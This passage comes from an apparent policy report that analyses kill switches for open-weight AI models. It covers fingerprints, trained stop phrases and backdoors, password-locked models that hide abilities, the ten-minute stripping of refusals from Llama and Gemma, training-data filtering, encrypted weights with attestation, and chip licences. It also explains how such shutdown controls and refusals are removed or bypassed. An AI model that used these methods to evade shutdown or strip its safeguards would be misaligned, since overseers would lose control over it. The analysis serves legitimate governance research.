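A company that hides 10 per cent of its traffic has a 99.5 per cent chance of being caught in 50 tests. If it hides 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 39 per cent, and inspectors need about 460 tests to raise it to 99 per cent. A model can hold enough fingerprints for that many tests. Cheng and colleagues put about a thousand into a model of roughly 7 billion weights with little loss of quality, and with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning.

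They call this "next-day security". After withdrawing a fingerprinted model, its owner could find public services that still offered it and take their deposits. The owner could not find someone running the model privately, because no inspector can query that person's machine, and a company that never signed the licence has no deposit to lose. If the switch is meant to prevent harm, detection the next day may also be too late.

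A hostile host may be able to defeat the fingerprints themselves. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent schemes and completely bypassed identification in all of them while keeping the model useful to customers. Four of the five authors had also worked on OML, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. *iSeal* (2025) claims a fingerprint that still works when the host manipulates the model's responses, where earlier methods fail. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes other methods as resilient to compression or fine-tuning. If such claims hold up, an owner could recognise derivatives that a hash would miss, but recognising a copy does not stop it from running.

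### Users who want the notice

Much of this pessimism concerns people who want to defeat the switch. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to summarise patient records has no reason to defeat it, and if the developer discovers that the model invents drug dosages, the hospital will want to know the same day. The launcher described at the start of this section works for this kind of user. It would work even better if it were built into the popular independent inference programs, because many users never change default settings.

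A switch for cooperative users can also warn them instead of shutting the model down. The program could regularly download a signed list of withdrawn models, compare it with the files on the machine and, if it finds a match, show a warning with a link to a corrected version. If it downloads the whole list instead of asking about one model, the developer doesn't learn which models each user runs. The list could include known derivatives if someone reports them. When the server is down, the program can keep using the last list it received, so the hospital's software still works if the developer goes bankrupt.

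An expiry date works in a similar way if it produces a notice instead of a lock. After a year, for example, the program could display a message that the developer no longer maintains the model and ask the user to confirm before continuing. Some people will click through it. The developer can probably reduce their number more by making the replacement free and easy to install than by making the check stricter.

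## Shutdown behaviour trained into the weights

A user can throw away a launcher and keep the model, so a developer might instead train the model itself to stop. The shutdown behaviour would then be part of the same weights that make the model work, so every copy of the file would contain it and there would be no separate line of code to delete.

### How a model learns to stop

To build such a switch, a developer fine-tunes the model on two kinds of examples: ordinary prompts paired with good answers, and prompts containing a trigger paired with a refusal, an empty reply or a useless answer. After enough examples, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Security researchers call a hidden trigger a backdoor, because they mostly study cases in which somebody plants one to make a model misbehave. A shutdown trigger works the same way but has a benign purpose.

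The trigger could be a stop phrase, which makes the model refuse whenever the phrase appears in its input. It could be a date, after which the model no longer gives useful answers. The developer could also train the model to work properly only when the prompt contains a password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained several models with passwords. They wanted to know whether safety testers can bring out abilities that a model hides, but the same training data would do for a lock:

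D = {(x, y) : y is a weak model's answer to x} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y is a strong model's answer to x}

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer the model learns to give, and p is the password, which goes before and after the prompt. The finished model has the abilities of the strong model but imitates the weak one until somebody enters the password.

For a real shutdown, a plain refusal would be safer than weak answers. A hospital notices at once when its model refuses to summarise a patient's record, but it may act on a bad summary without realising the model has changed.

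### A signal that has to come through the prompt

During inference, the model processes only the input it gets from the program running it, which may include standing instructions, the user's question, documents and search results. Whoever runs the copy decides what goes into that input. A stop phrase therefore works only if it is in the input, and a user who wants to keep the model running won't type it.

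A shutdown triggered by a date would not require anyone to send a signal. But weights contain no clock, so the model has to work out the date from what it reads, such as an instruction that states it or a news article about recent events. A user can leave the date out or give an earlier one. The switch would mostly shut down models whose users give them accurate information, such as an office that has connected its model to a calendar.

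A password needs no shutdown order, since every copy is locked until the user enters the password. But the developer has to give the password to every legitimate user and cannot revoke it, because nothing in the weights makes it expire. If one user leaks it, anyone who has it can unlock any copy.

The developer could put a stop phrase on popular web pages, where models that search the web might read it. This would reach some copies without their users' help, but not those that run offline. A user who knew the phrase could also use a simple program to delete it from the search results.

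### Backdoors that nobody can find

A user can't filter out a phrase they don't know, so the developer might keep the trigger secret until it is needed. How well this could work depends on whether a trigger can stay hidden in a model's weights from someone who can inspect all of them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in some cases, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that the model's user cannot detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test the bank runs, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

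Their first method relies on digital signatures, which also kept strangers from forging the launcher's permits. The altered classifier treats every input as a message that may carry a signature:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

In this formula, h is the original classifier, w is most of the input, y is one bit that the key's owner sets to choose the outcome, and σ is the part of the input that can hold a signature. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the signature made a model refuse instead of approving a loan, it would be a shutdown order that nobody without the private key could forge.

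However, the guarantee protects the backdoor against people who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from people who can read the weights, which includes anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Their second method does hide the backdoor from such a person, but for a much simpler kind of model, a network with a single hidden layer. Training starts by drawing random lists of numbers g. Each of them gives the network one feature of the input x, namely cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a random shift. The network then learns how much weight to give each feature. An attacker runs exactly this procedure on the agreed data, but secretly draws every g so that ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 3.5, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an input then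 moves each cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + k⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

All the features change sign together, so the decision flips. To tell these rigged lists from ordinary random ones, an observer would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Somebody who has all the weights and all the training data still can't tell whether the network has a backdoor. (The proof also assumes that the trained classifier is never too close to undecided.)

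The result offers little to the designer of a shutdown switch. It covers small classifiers whose features are sampled once and then left unchanged, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive the further training that networks usually get. Using the key can also expose it. A triggered input is the original plus k, so anyone who sees both can subtract the original to find k, then trigger the backdoor on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether a single backdoor can stay hidden from someone reading the weights and also prevent people who have seen it work from triggering it themselves.

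The theorem is also about detection, which would hardly matter if the law required a switch, because every holder would know that the model contained one. Holders who objected to the switch would want to remove it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A hidden backdoor can be built to survive further training by the bank. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the error, and leaves a weight alone if small changes to it don't affect the output. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any yes-or-no classifier can be rebuilt so that this is true of every weight. They run three copies of the network side by side and take the majority vote. Changing one weight can alter the vote of at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and gradient descent changes nothing.

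This would not protect a published model for long, because a holder who notices the three identical copies can keep one and train it. It would also prevent honest users from fine-tuning the model. The signature backdoor resists ordinary training in a different way. Ordinary training examples contain no valid signature, so they never trigger the check and produce no error there for training to correct. A stop phrase might survive ordinary fine-tuning for a similar reason.

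Two years later, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) described ways to remove backdoors without finding them first. One example is a program that adds two numbers on a scale that wraps around like a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number hides the original question, so a trap set for x + y has no special effect. The final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time, and repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

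The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical form, for example when they are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's good answers have such a form, and the 2024 paper describes its evidence for real-world models as preliminary. The paper does establish that a backdoor can be removable even when it is impossible to detect.

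### When other people learn the trigger

Developers of language models would most likely install a shutdown trigger with labelled examples, as described above. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a trigger installed only in this way cannot keep its rule secret from a well-equipped holder. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a holder who has collected that many can run the same procedure and get a program that recognises it too. The developer cannot avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, because the model could not learn it from examples either.

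Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the key was complicated enough that recovering it is a known hard problem, both stayed at chance.

A developer can escape the result by writing the trigger into the weights directly or by manipulating the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues did in 2022. The holder also needs examples of the trigger, which having the weights doesn't automatically provide, but the developer would provide them by using the shutdown switch. One shutdown order is enough to build a filter if the trigger is a fixed phrase, and the first few orders give users material for one if the trigger is a family of phrases.

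Once outsiders know the phrase, they can also use it against people who depend on the model. Someone could put it in an email, a web page or a job application that a model is likely to read. An assistant that sorts a company's email would shut down at the first message containing it. The developer can't change the phrase in copies already in use. Users could block the attack by filtering out the phrase, but that would also disable the switch.

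Signatures only partly solve this. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it won't work if copied into a different prompt. To trigger a shutdown this way, the developer would have to see each user's prompt and sign that exact text, which is impossible when the model runs on somebody else's machine. A signature on a general order to stop would work in any prompt, but anyone could then copy the order and reuse it. This does no harm if the shutdown is meant to be permanent. But the suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 19 days, and after a suspension like that, anyone who had kept the signed order could still use it to stop copies of the model.

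### Unlocking a model with one example

A password lock would be a more serious obstacle than a stop phrase, because it blocks the model until the user enters the password or bypasses the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much work it takes to bypass one.

The researchers locked models of about 7 billion weights on five tasks, including writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. For code, the locked model learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with about 1 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to problems held out from the locking data, and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

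On tasks that require a long answer, fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the locked ability, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad, they could often still recover most of the ability by rewarding the good answers.

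Fine-tuning recovered less of the locked ability when the examples were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, even fine-tuning on good examples never matched the performance that the password unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable for abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples. These limits would matter little to someone unlocking a general-purpose model, because correct answers to ordinary questions are easy to find. The researchers did not design their locks to resist removal, so a developer who tried to might make locks that are harder to remove.

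A secret stop phrase may be harder to train away than a password lock. The holder of a password-locked model can see bad answers and correct them, but the holder of a model with a stop phrase sees only good ones and does not know which prompts to train on. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and co-authors, used hidden triggers of this kind to set off unwanted behaviour. Much earlier work on backdoors had assumed that somebody planted them through the training data and that the defender could search that data. *Sleeper Agents* dropped this assumption, which Greenblatt and colleagues think makes the problem considerably harder. The holder of an open-weight model often has no access to the training data either. The choice for shutdown is therefore between a password, which stops the model by default but is easy to remove, and a stop phrase, which may stay in the weights for years without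 anyone entering it.

### Ten minutes to remove the refusals

Most released chatbots already have a kind of trained shutdown, because their developers have taught them to refuse dangerous requests. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published tests of these refusals in open-weight models. The newspaper used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprinted the report. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

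The newspaper reported that the models answered, which does not show that the answers would have worked. For a shutdown switch, the accuracy of the answers matters less than the speed of the alteration, which shows how little effort it takes to remove a trained refusal and keep a usable model. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since the previous year, and that others had downloaded these 13 million times, which works out to about 3,700 downloads per model. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads, but they suggest that most people who want a model without refusals do not need to alter one themselves.

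Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before releasing them. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not publish models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Alice gave its findings to the newspaper without first telling either company.

Nobody in this test tried to remove a stop phrase, and a trained shutdown might be harder to remove than ordinary refusals. It would have to be far harder to remove to be of any use months after release.

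Safeguards can also disappear without anyone attacking them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it. Standard tests often missed the change. If a shutdown trigger faded in the same way, neither the user nor the developer would have a reason to notice until someone tried to use it.

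### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Researchers have tried for years to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In 2024 Tamirisa and co-authors proposed TAR, which trains a model against a simulated attacker who tampers with it. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Qi and co-authors re-examined TAR later that year and found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. (This is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien who wrote *Deployment corrections*.) The paper gives this as its reason for not using TAR for comparison. It also says that attackers could consistently undo the methods available when it was written within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer. A step is one round of adjusting the weights to a small batch of text.

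O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the earlier methods were applied too late in training. Jain and co-authors argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. The results with password locks fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

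The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first filtered the text to remove material related to biological weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the main training stage and 9.36 per cent of a shorter final stage. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a small AI classifier, which cleared about half of them for use. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

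The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to clean it up first, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original just by choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the cleaned-up questions, but they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

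The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models resisted it substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues describe them as more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

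The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They expect finding good material to be the attacker's main difficulty. Their dataset was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and a collection of dangerous information would probably be harder to assemble. Applying that cost to other attackers is a guess, and someone who already has the material, such as a state weapons programme, would not have to pay it.

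Filtering works less well when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well because they could still read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool may not gain much from the model. Someone who can find the papers but cannot understand them may gain more.

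The models were also small and deliberately undertrained. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version scored 50 per cent on the original biology test, and none of the models had the usual training for conversation. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well filtering would work in a model like Mistral Large 4, which has about 150 times as many weights. OpenAI has already removed dangerous material from the training data of its open GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that models trained on filtered data might become "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using them for harm.

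### One missing ability and a general off switch

Filtering worked for detailed scientific knowledge, which a model can only get from a small part of its training text. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language had less success, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differed because toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, general tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits both sets of results.

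Stopping on command is also a propensity. A model with a trained off switch must work normally until the order comes, so it keeps everything it needs to answer questions. Removing the switch only requires changing when the model uses what it knows, whereas restoring missing knowledge requires finding it elsewhere and teaching it to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one example to change when a model used its knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to try to restore missing knowledge and largely failed. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

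Before publishing the weights, a developer worried about one narrow danger can therefore usefully filter the training data, attack the finished model and report how much fine-tuning it withstood. A regulator could make such a test a condition of release. This approach will probably be harder for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because much of what a model needs to break into computers is ordinary programming knowledge, which appears in a large share of its training text and which most users want it to have.

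Filtering also has to happen before training, so it only helps with dangers the developer has thought of by then. If someone discovers a new danger a year after release, the developer can leave the relevant material out of its next model, but copies of the old model will still have the knowledge.

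## Encrypted weights and switches in the chip

Anyone who can read and change a model's weights can train a switch out of them. To prevent this, a developer could publish only encrypted weights and release the key only to computers that keep it hidden from their owners. This design comes closest to a switch that users cannot remove.

Hiding the weights from a machine's owner while the model runs depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose code and data even the owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the memory this code uses, which an ordinary launcher leaves readable, and blocks other programs from reading it. Cloud providers mostly sell this protection to customers who don't want the provider's staff to see their data. A kill switch would instead have to protect the developer's secret from the machine's owner.

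### A model that runs on a 24-hour key

The developer encrypts the weights W with a secret key K and publishes the result, Enc(K, W). The encrypted file is about as large as the original and just as easy to copy, but it is useless without K.

To get K, a user's computer must prove what it is, a step called attestation. The manufacturer has put a private key into each processor and signed a certificate for the matching public key. When the user starts the inference program, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs a report containing the hash, a random number that the developer's server has just sent, and a public key that the program has just generated. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then looks up the hash on its list of programs that never reveal the weights. For a model like Mistral Large 4, the graphics processors must pass a similar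 check, because the weights end up in their memory.

If the checks pass, the server encrypts K with the program's public key and sends it with an expiry time. Only the program inside the protected area can open this message. The program then decrypts the weights there and starts answering questions.

K never expires, since it will always open the same file. "24-hour key" means that the approved program erases K and the decrypted weights after 24 hours unless it has received an extension. The developer relies on the attestation for evidence that this program, and not a modified one, is running. Encrypting the weights with a new key every day wouldn't remove this dependence, because an old key would still open the file it was made for. It would also require users to download half a terabyte daily.

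Suppose a hospital's program asks for an extension every 12 hours, and the developer withdraws the model on a Tuesday morning.

| Time | What happens | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The computer passes attestation and receives the key | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Monday 21:00 | The server extends the permission | Tuesday 21:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The server extends it again | Wednesday 09:00 |
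| Tuesday 10:00 | The developer withdraws the model | Wednesday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 21:00 | The server refuses an extension | Wednesday 09:00 |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The program erases the key and the decrypted weights | Ended |

The model stops 23 hours after the decision. The program could stop as soon as the server refuses an extension, which would save 12 hours, but a user could keep those hours by unplugging the network cable on Tuesday evening. If permission lasts T hours and the program requests an extension every r hours, a disconnected copy stops between T − r and T hours after the withdrawal. The server can also be down for T − r hours without stopping anyone's model. A developer who wants a faster shutdown therefore has to run a more reliable server. With one-hour permissions and an extension every half hour, copies would begin to stop after the server had been down for half an hour,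 and a one-hour outage would stop every copy.

Like the launcher's weekly permit, this switch works on offline copies, because they stop when they receive no message. The user could replace the launcher but can't replace the approved program, since a different program has a different hash and the server won't give it K. Fine-tuned models also keep the switch if every program on the list saves them in encrypted form.

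### What the holder of a locked model gives up

The lock works only if users never get the decrypted weights, and this takes away most of what they want from an open model. Researchers can't inspect the weights to study how the model works or to look for a backdoor. Users can fine-tune the model only with a program the developer has approved, and they need similar approval to compress it, merge it with another model or move it to a type of chip the server doesn't recognise. They also can't count on the model continuing to run, because every copy stops within a day if the developer goes bankrupt or decides to shut down the server.

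If a model can run only with a revocable key, users cannot freely inspect, change and keep it, so it is not open in the usual sense, even if the download is free. It is something like a hosted model that runs in the customer's building. A law that required this lock for every open-weight model would in effect forbid open weights.

Encrypted weights could still be a useful product. A hospital could keep its patient records on its own machines while the developer kept the ability to withdraw the model, which a contract can't guarantee for a copy on a customer's premises. The developer could also leave the decryption key K with a trustee who would publish it if the developer went out of business. The hospital could then keep using the model, but so could everyone else, and nobody could remotely shut it down again.

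### One opened copy

A user who gets K, or copies the decrypted weights out of the protected area once, can publish an ordinary file that runs without attestation or a server. The lock therefore has to withstand every attempt by every holder. If each of n holders has an independent probability p of opening it, the chance that the model stays locked is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, the model has a 90 per cent chance of staying locked among 100 customers, a 37 per cent chance among 1,000 and about a 0.005 per cent chance among 10,000. Real attempts aren't independent because people share their methods, so once a method is widely published, the lock is less likely to hold than the formula gives. These estimates support using such a lock for a short list of customers whom the developer has checked, and are strong evidence against relying on it for a file that anyone may download.

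In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that a determined holder could carry out with less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated patterns reveal something about the contents. The researchers used these patterns to recover the private keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Such keys also let them defeat the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics processors and run AI programs without the protection. A few weeks earlier, a group that included researchers at KU Leuven had published Battering RAM, which uses a device costing about $50 to break into an older type of protected memory.

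Someone with a stolen attestation key could write a program that saves the weights to disk, then sign a report that falsely identifies it as the approved program. The server would send K. The developer could block that processor after discovering the fraud, but K would still decrypt every copy of the file people had already downloaded.

Intel and AMD treat attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their protection. That is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and cameras keep strangers away from the machines, but here the attacker owns the machine. Some attacks don't require touching the hardware. StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA published in January 2026, lets whoever runs an AMD server interfere with a protected program by changing a processor setting. AMD issued a fix, and because an attestation report includes the version of the processor's internal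 software, a developer can refuse keys to machines that lack the fix. Changing how a processor encrypts its memory, however, usually means buying a new processor.

### Licences for the chip itself

A leaked copy still needs a chip to run on, so some researchers would put the switch in the chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a digital licence on the chip that a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down, whatever model its owner wanted to run.

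RAND, an American research organisation, had examined a similar mechanism a month earlier in a working paper by Kulp and co-authors. It is called "offline licensing" because the chip doesn't need a connection, and someone can bring it a licence file on a memory stick instead. The paper also describes a "fixed set", a group of chips that can communicate quickly only with one another, which would stop a buyer from joining many small purchases into a supercomputer. This could prevent a large training run, but it would do little to stop someone from running a leaked model that needs only eight chips.

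*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) builds on the RAND proposal and sets out how a licence would work:

1. The regulator writes a small file with the chip's identity, a number of clock cycles and a licence number, and signs it with a private key.
2. When the chip starts, it first makes sure that its own control software is genuine, then looks in its memory for a licence.
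3. It checks the signature and the identity. The licence number has to be higher than any it has used before, so the owner can't use a file twice.
4. The chip adds the permitted cycles to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip running at 1.5 gigahertz goes through 1.5 × 10⁹ cycles a second, so a licence for 30 days of continuous work would permit about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Because the chip counts cycles, its owner can't extend the licence by setting the clock back. But a chip that works only a tenth of the time would take 300 days to use up the same licence, and an owner could store several licences for later. This delay matters less for export control, which aims to make a smuggled chip lose its value over time, than for a shutdown that has to take effect by the next day. For a shutdown that fast, the regulator would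 have to issue licences for a few hours' work at a time, and someone would have to keep delivering them to every disconnected site.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists theft and illegal resale among the main reasons for such licences. The licences suit those cases because the regulator wants the whole chip to stop, but they are a clumsy way to recall a model. If a hospital runs a withdrawn language model and a program for reading X-rays on the same chip, the regulator can only stop both or let both run.

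### Chips that check what they run

To stop one model and leave the others alone, a chip has to identify which model it is running. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could be used for this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) summarizes the design as a sealed, tamper-proof box that holds each powerful chip and a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor can enforce agreed limits, such as a cap on the amount of computation, and prove to an outsider, without revealing the user's data, that the chip has kept to them.

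The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers both new chips with the supervisor built in and retrofits for existing ones. The hardware includes the supervisor (called a guarantee processor), the secure enclosure and, in one design, an interlock that controls the data going in and out. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. That would suit a shutdown switch well, because nobody knows when the chips are made which models will turn out to be dangerous. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEG as conceptual in June 2025.

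Even a perfect supervisor would need a way to recognise a withdrawn model. A list of forbidden hashes fails on derivatives, as it did for the launcher, and a user can change a file completely without changing the model at all. In a simple network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is W₂ f(W₁x), where f applies the same function to each number in a list. If P is a matrix that only shuffles the order of a list, and Pᵀ shuffles it back, then

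(W₂Pᵀ) f(P W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

The shuffled network gives exactly the same answers, but both of its weight tables look different. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, far too many to list. The supervisor could instead send the model test questions and compare the answers, much as the inspectors in OML 1.0 do, but an owner who expected the test could train the model to answer differently.

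Russell avoids this problem by proposing to replace today's computers (type A), which run any software not known to be malicious, with machines (type B) that run only software known to be safe. At first the hardware would only check that an authorised producer had signed the software, a familiar technique. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its own safety that the hardware could check quickly. He calls the switch to type B "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and suggests that software companies could speed it up by making new versions of their products for type B machines only.

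A shuffled or fine-tuned copy of a withdrawn model would not run on a type B machine because it has no valid signature. The check would have to cover the weights as well as the program, or a signed inference program could load any file its user chose. This would catch leaked copies, but only by extending the restrictions of the encrypted model to everything on the machine. For example, a student who fine-tuned a small model would need someone's signature before trying it out.

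Russell prefers proofs partly because they would avoid licensing authorities, which he expects to be cumbersome and perhaps restrictive. Yet in the same testimony he writes that nobody knows how to state a useful safety criterion that would rule out just the dangerous systems, so there is not yet a criterion that a language model could be proved to meet. A proof would also work poorly as a kill switch. If a model provably never does X, and people later discover that the danger was Y, the proof is still correct and the machine will still accept it until someone updates the rule in the hardware. A signature is cruder but can have an expiry date, which makes it better for recalling a model.

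### Old chips, foreign chips and stolen keys

None of this affects chips that people already own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and longer to replace the hardware in use. An update to the control software could add licences to some existing chips sooner, but their owners would have to install it. A single older server with eight suitable chips is enough to run a leaked copy of a model like Large 4.

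Russell argues for using hardware because only a few producers can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments therefore have only a few companies to regulate, but some of those companies answer to governments that may not join. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an American advocacy group that supports tighter export controls, quotes the former official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. On that measure, 40 Huawei chips could replace a server with eight American chips. This is a rough guide, since running a large model depends on memory as well as speed. Such a gap makes a leaked model more expensive to run but doesn't prevent people from running it. Smaller models run on ordinary laptops, which these proposals mostly leave out.

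A chip switch limits the damage from a physical attack better than encrypted weights do, because unlocking one chip frees only that chip, while unlocking one model releases it to the world. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes making even this hard by spreading thousands of security blocks of different designs through the chip, so that an attacker can't disable the licence check by cutting one connection. If each chip takes a specialist a week, unlocking 10,000 smuggled chips would take 10,000 weeks of specialist work, but someone who wants to run one leaked model needs to unlock only eight chips.

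This advantage disappears if someone steals a master key. A thief with the regulator's signing key could write unlimited licences for every chip in the scheme, and an offline chip could not learn that the key had been revoked. The manufacturer's key for certifying processors would be just as valuable, because a thief could use it to pass off ordinary computers as protected ones and collect the keys to any developer's encrypted models. As a defence, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before a chip may run. If three regulators must all sign each licence, a thief needs three keys, but any one regulator can stop every chip by not signing. Requiring only two of the three signatures prevents this, but also means a thief needs only two keys.

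### Who would hold the switch

Many governments would worry more about the lawful owner of the key than about a thief. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. There was no public proof of the accusation, and Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but the episode shows how buyers would react to a real kill switch.

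Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, states that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. The company argues that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares the switch to a dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way in for the authorities. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access, because the chip protected the relevant data with a checksum of only 16 bits. The Clipper Chip supports the objections that a built-in control frightens honest customers and that it may not bind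 the people it is meant for.

Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and elsewhere, and parts of its case are too broad. It objects to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a licence scheme could be public, with rules that every buyer accepts in advance. A law could also exempt chips for scanners and cars. The objection that a switch creates a single point of failure is harder to answer. Somebody has to hold the signing keys, and the more chips depend on them, the more an attacker gains by stealing them or blocking licence renewals.

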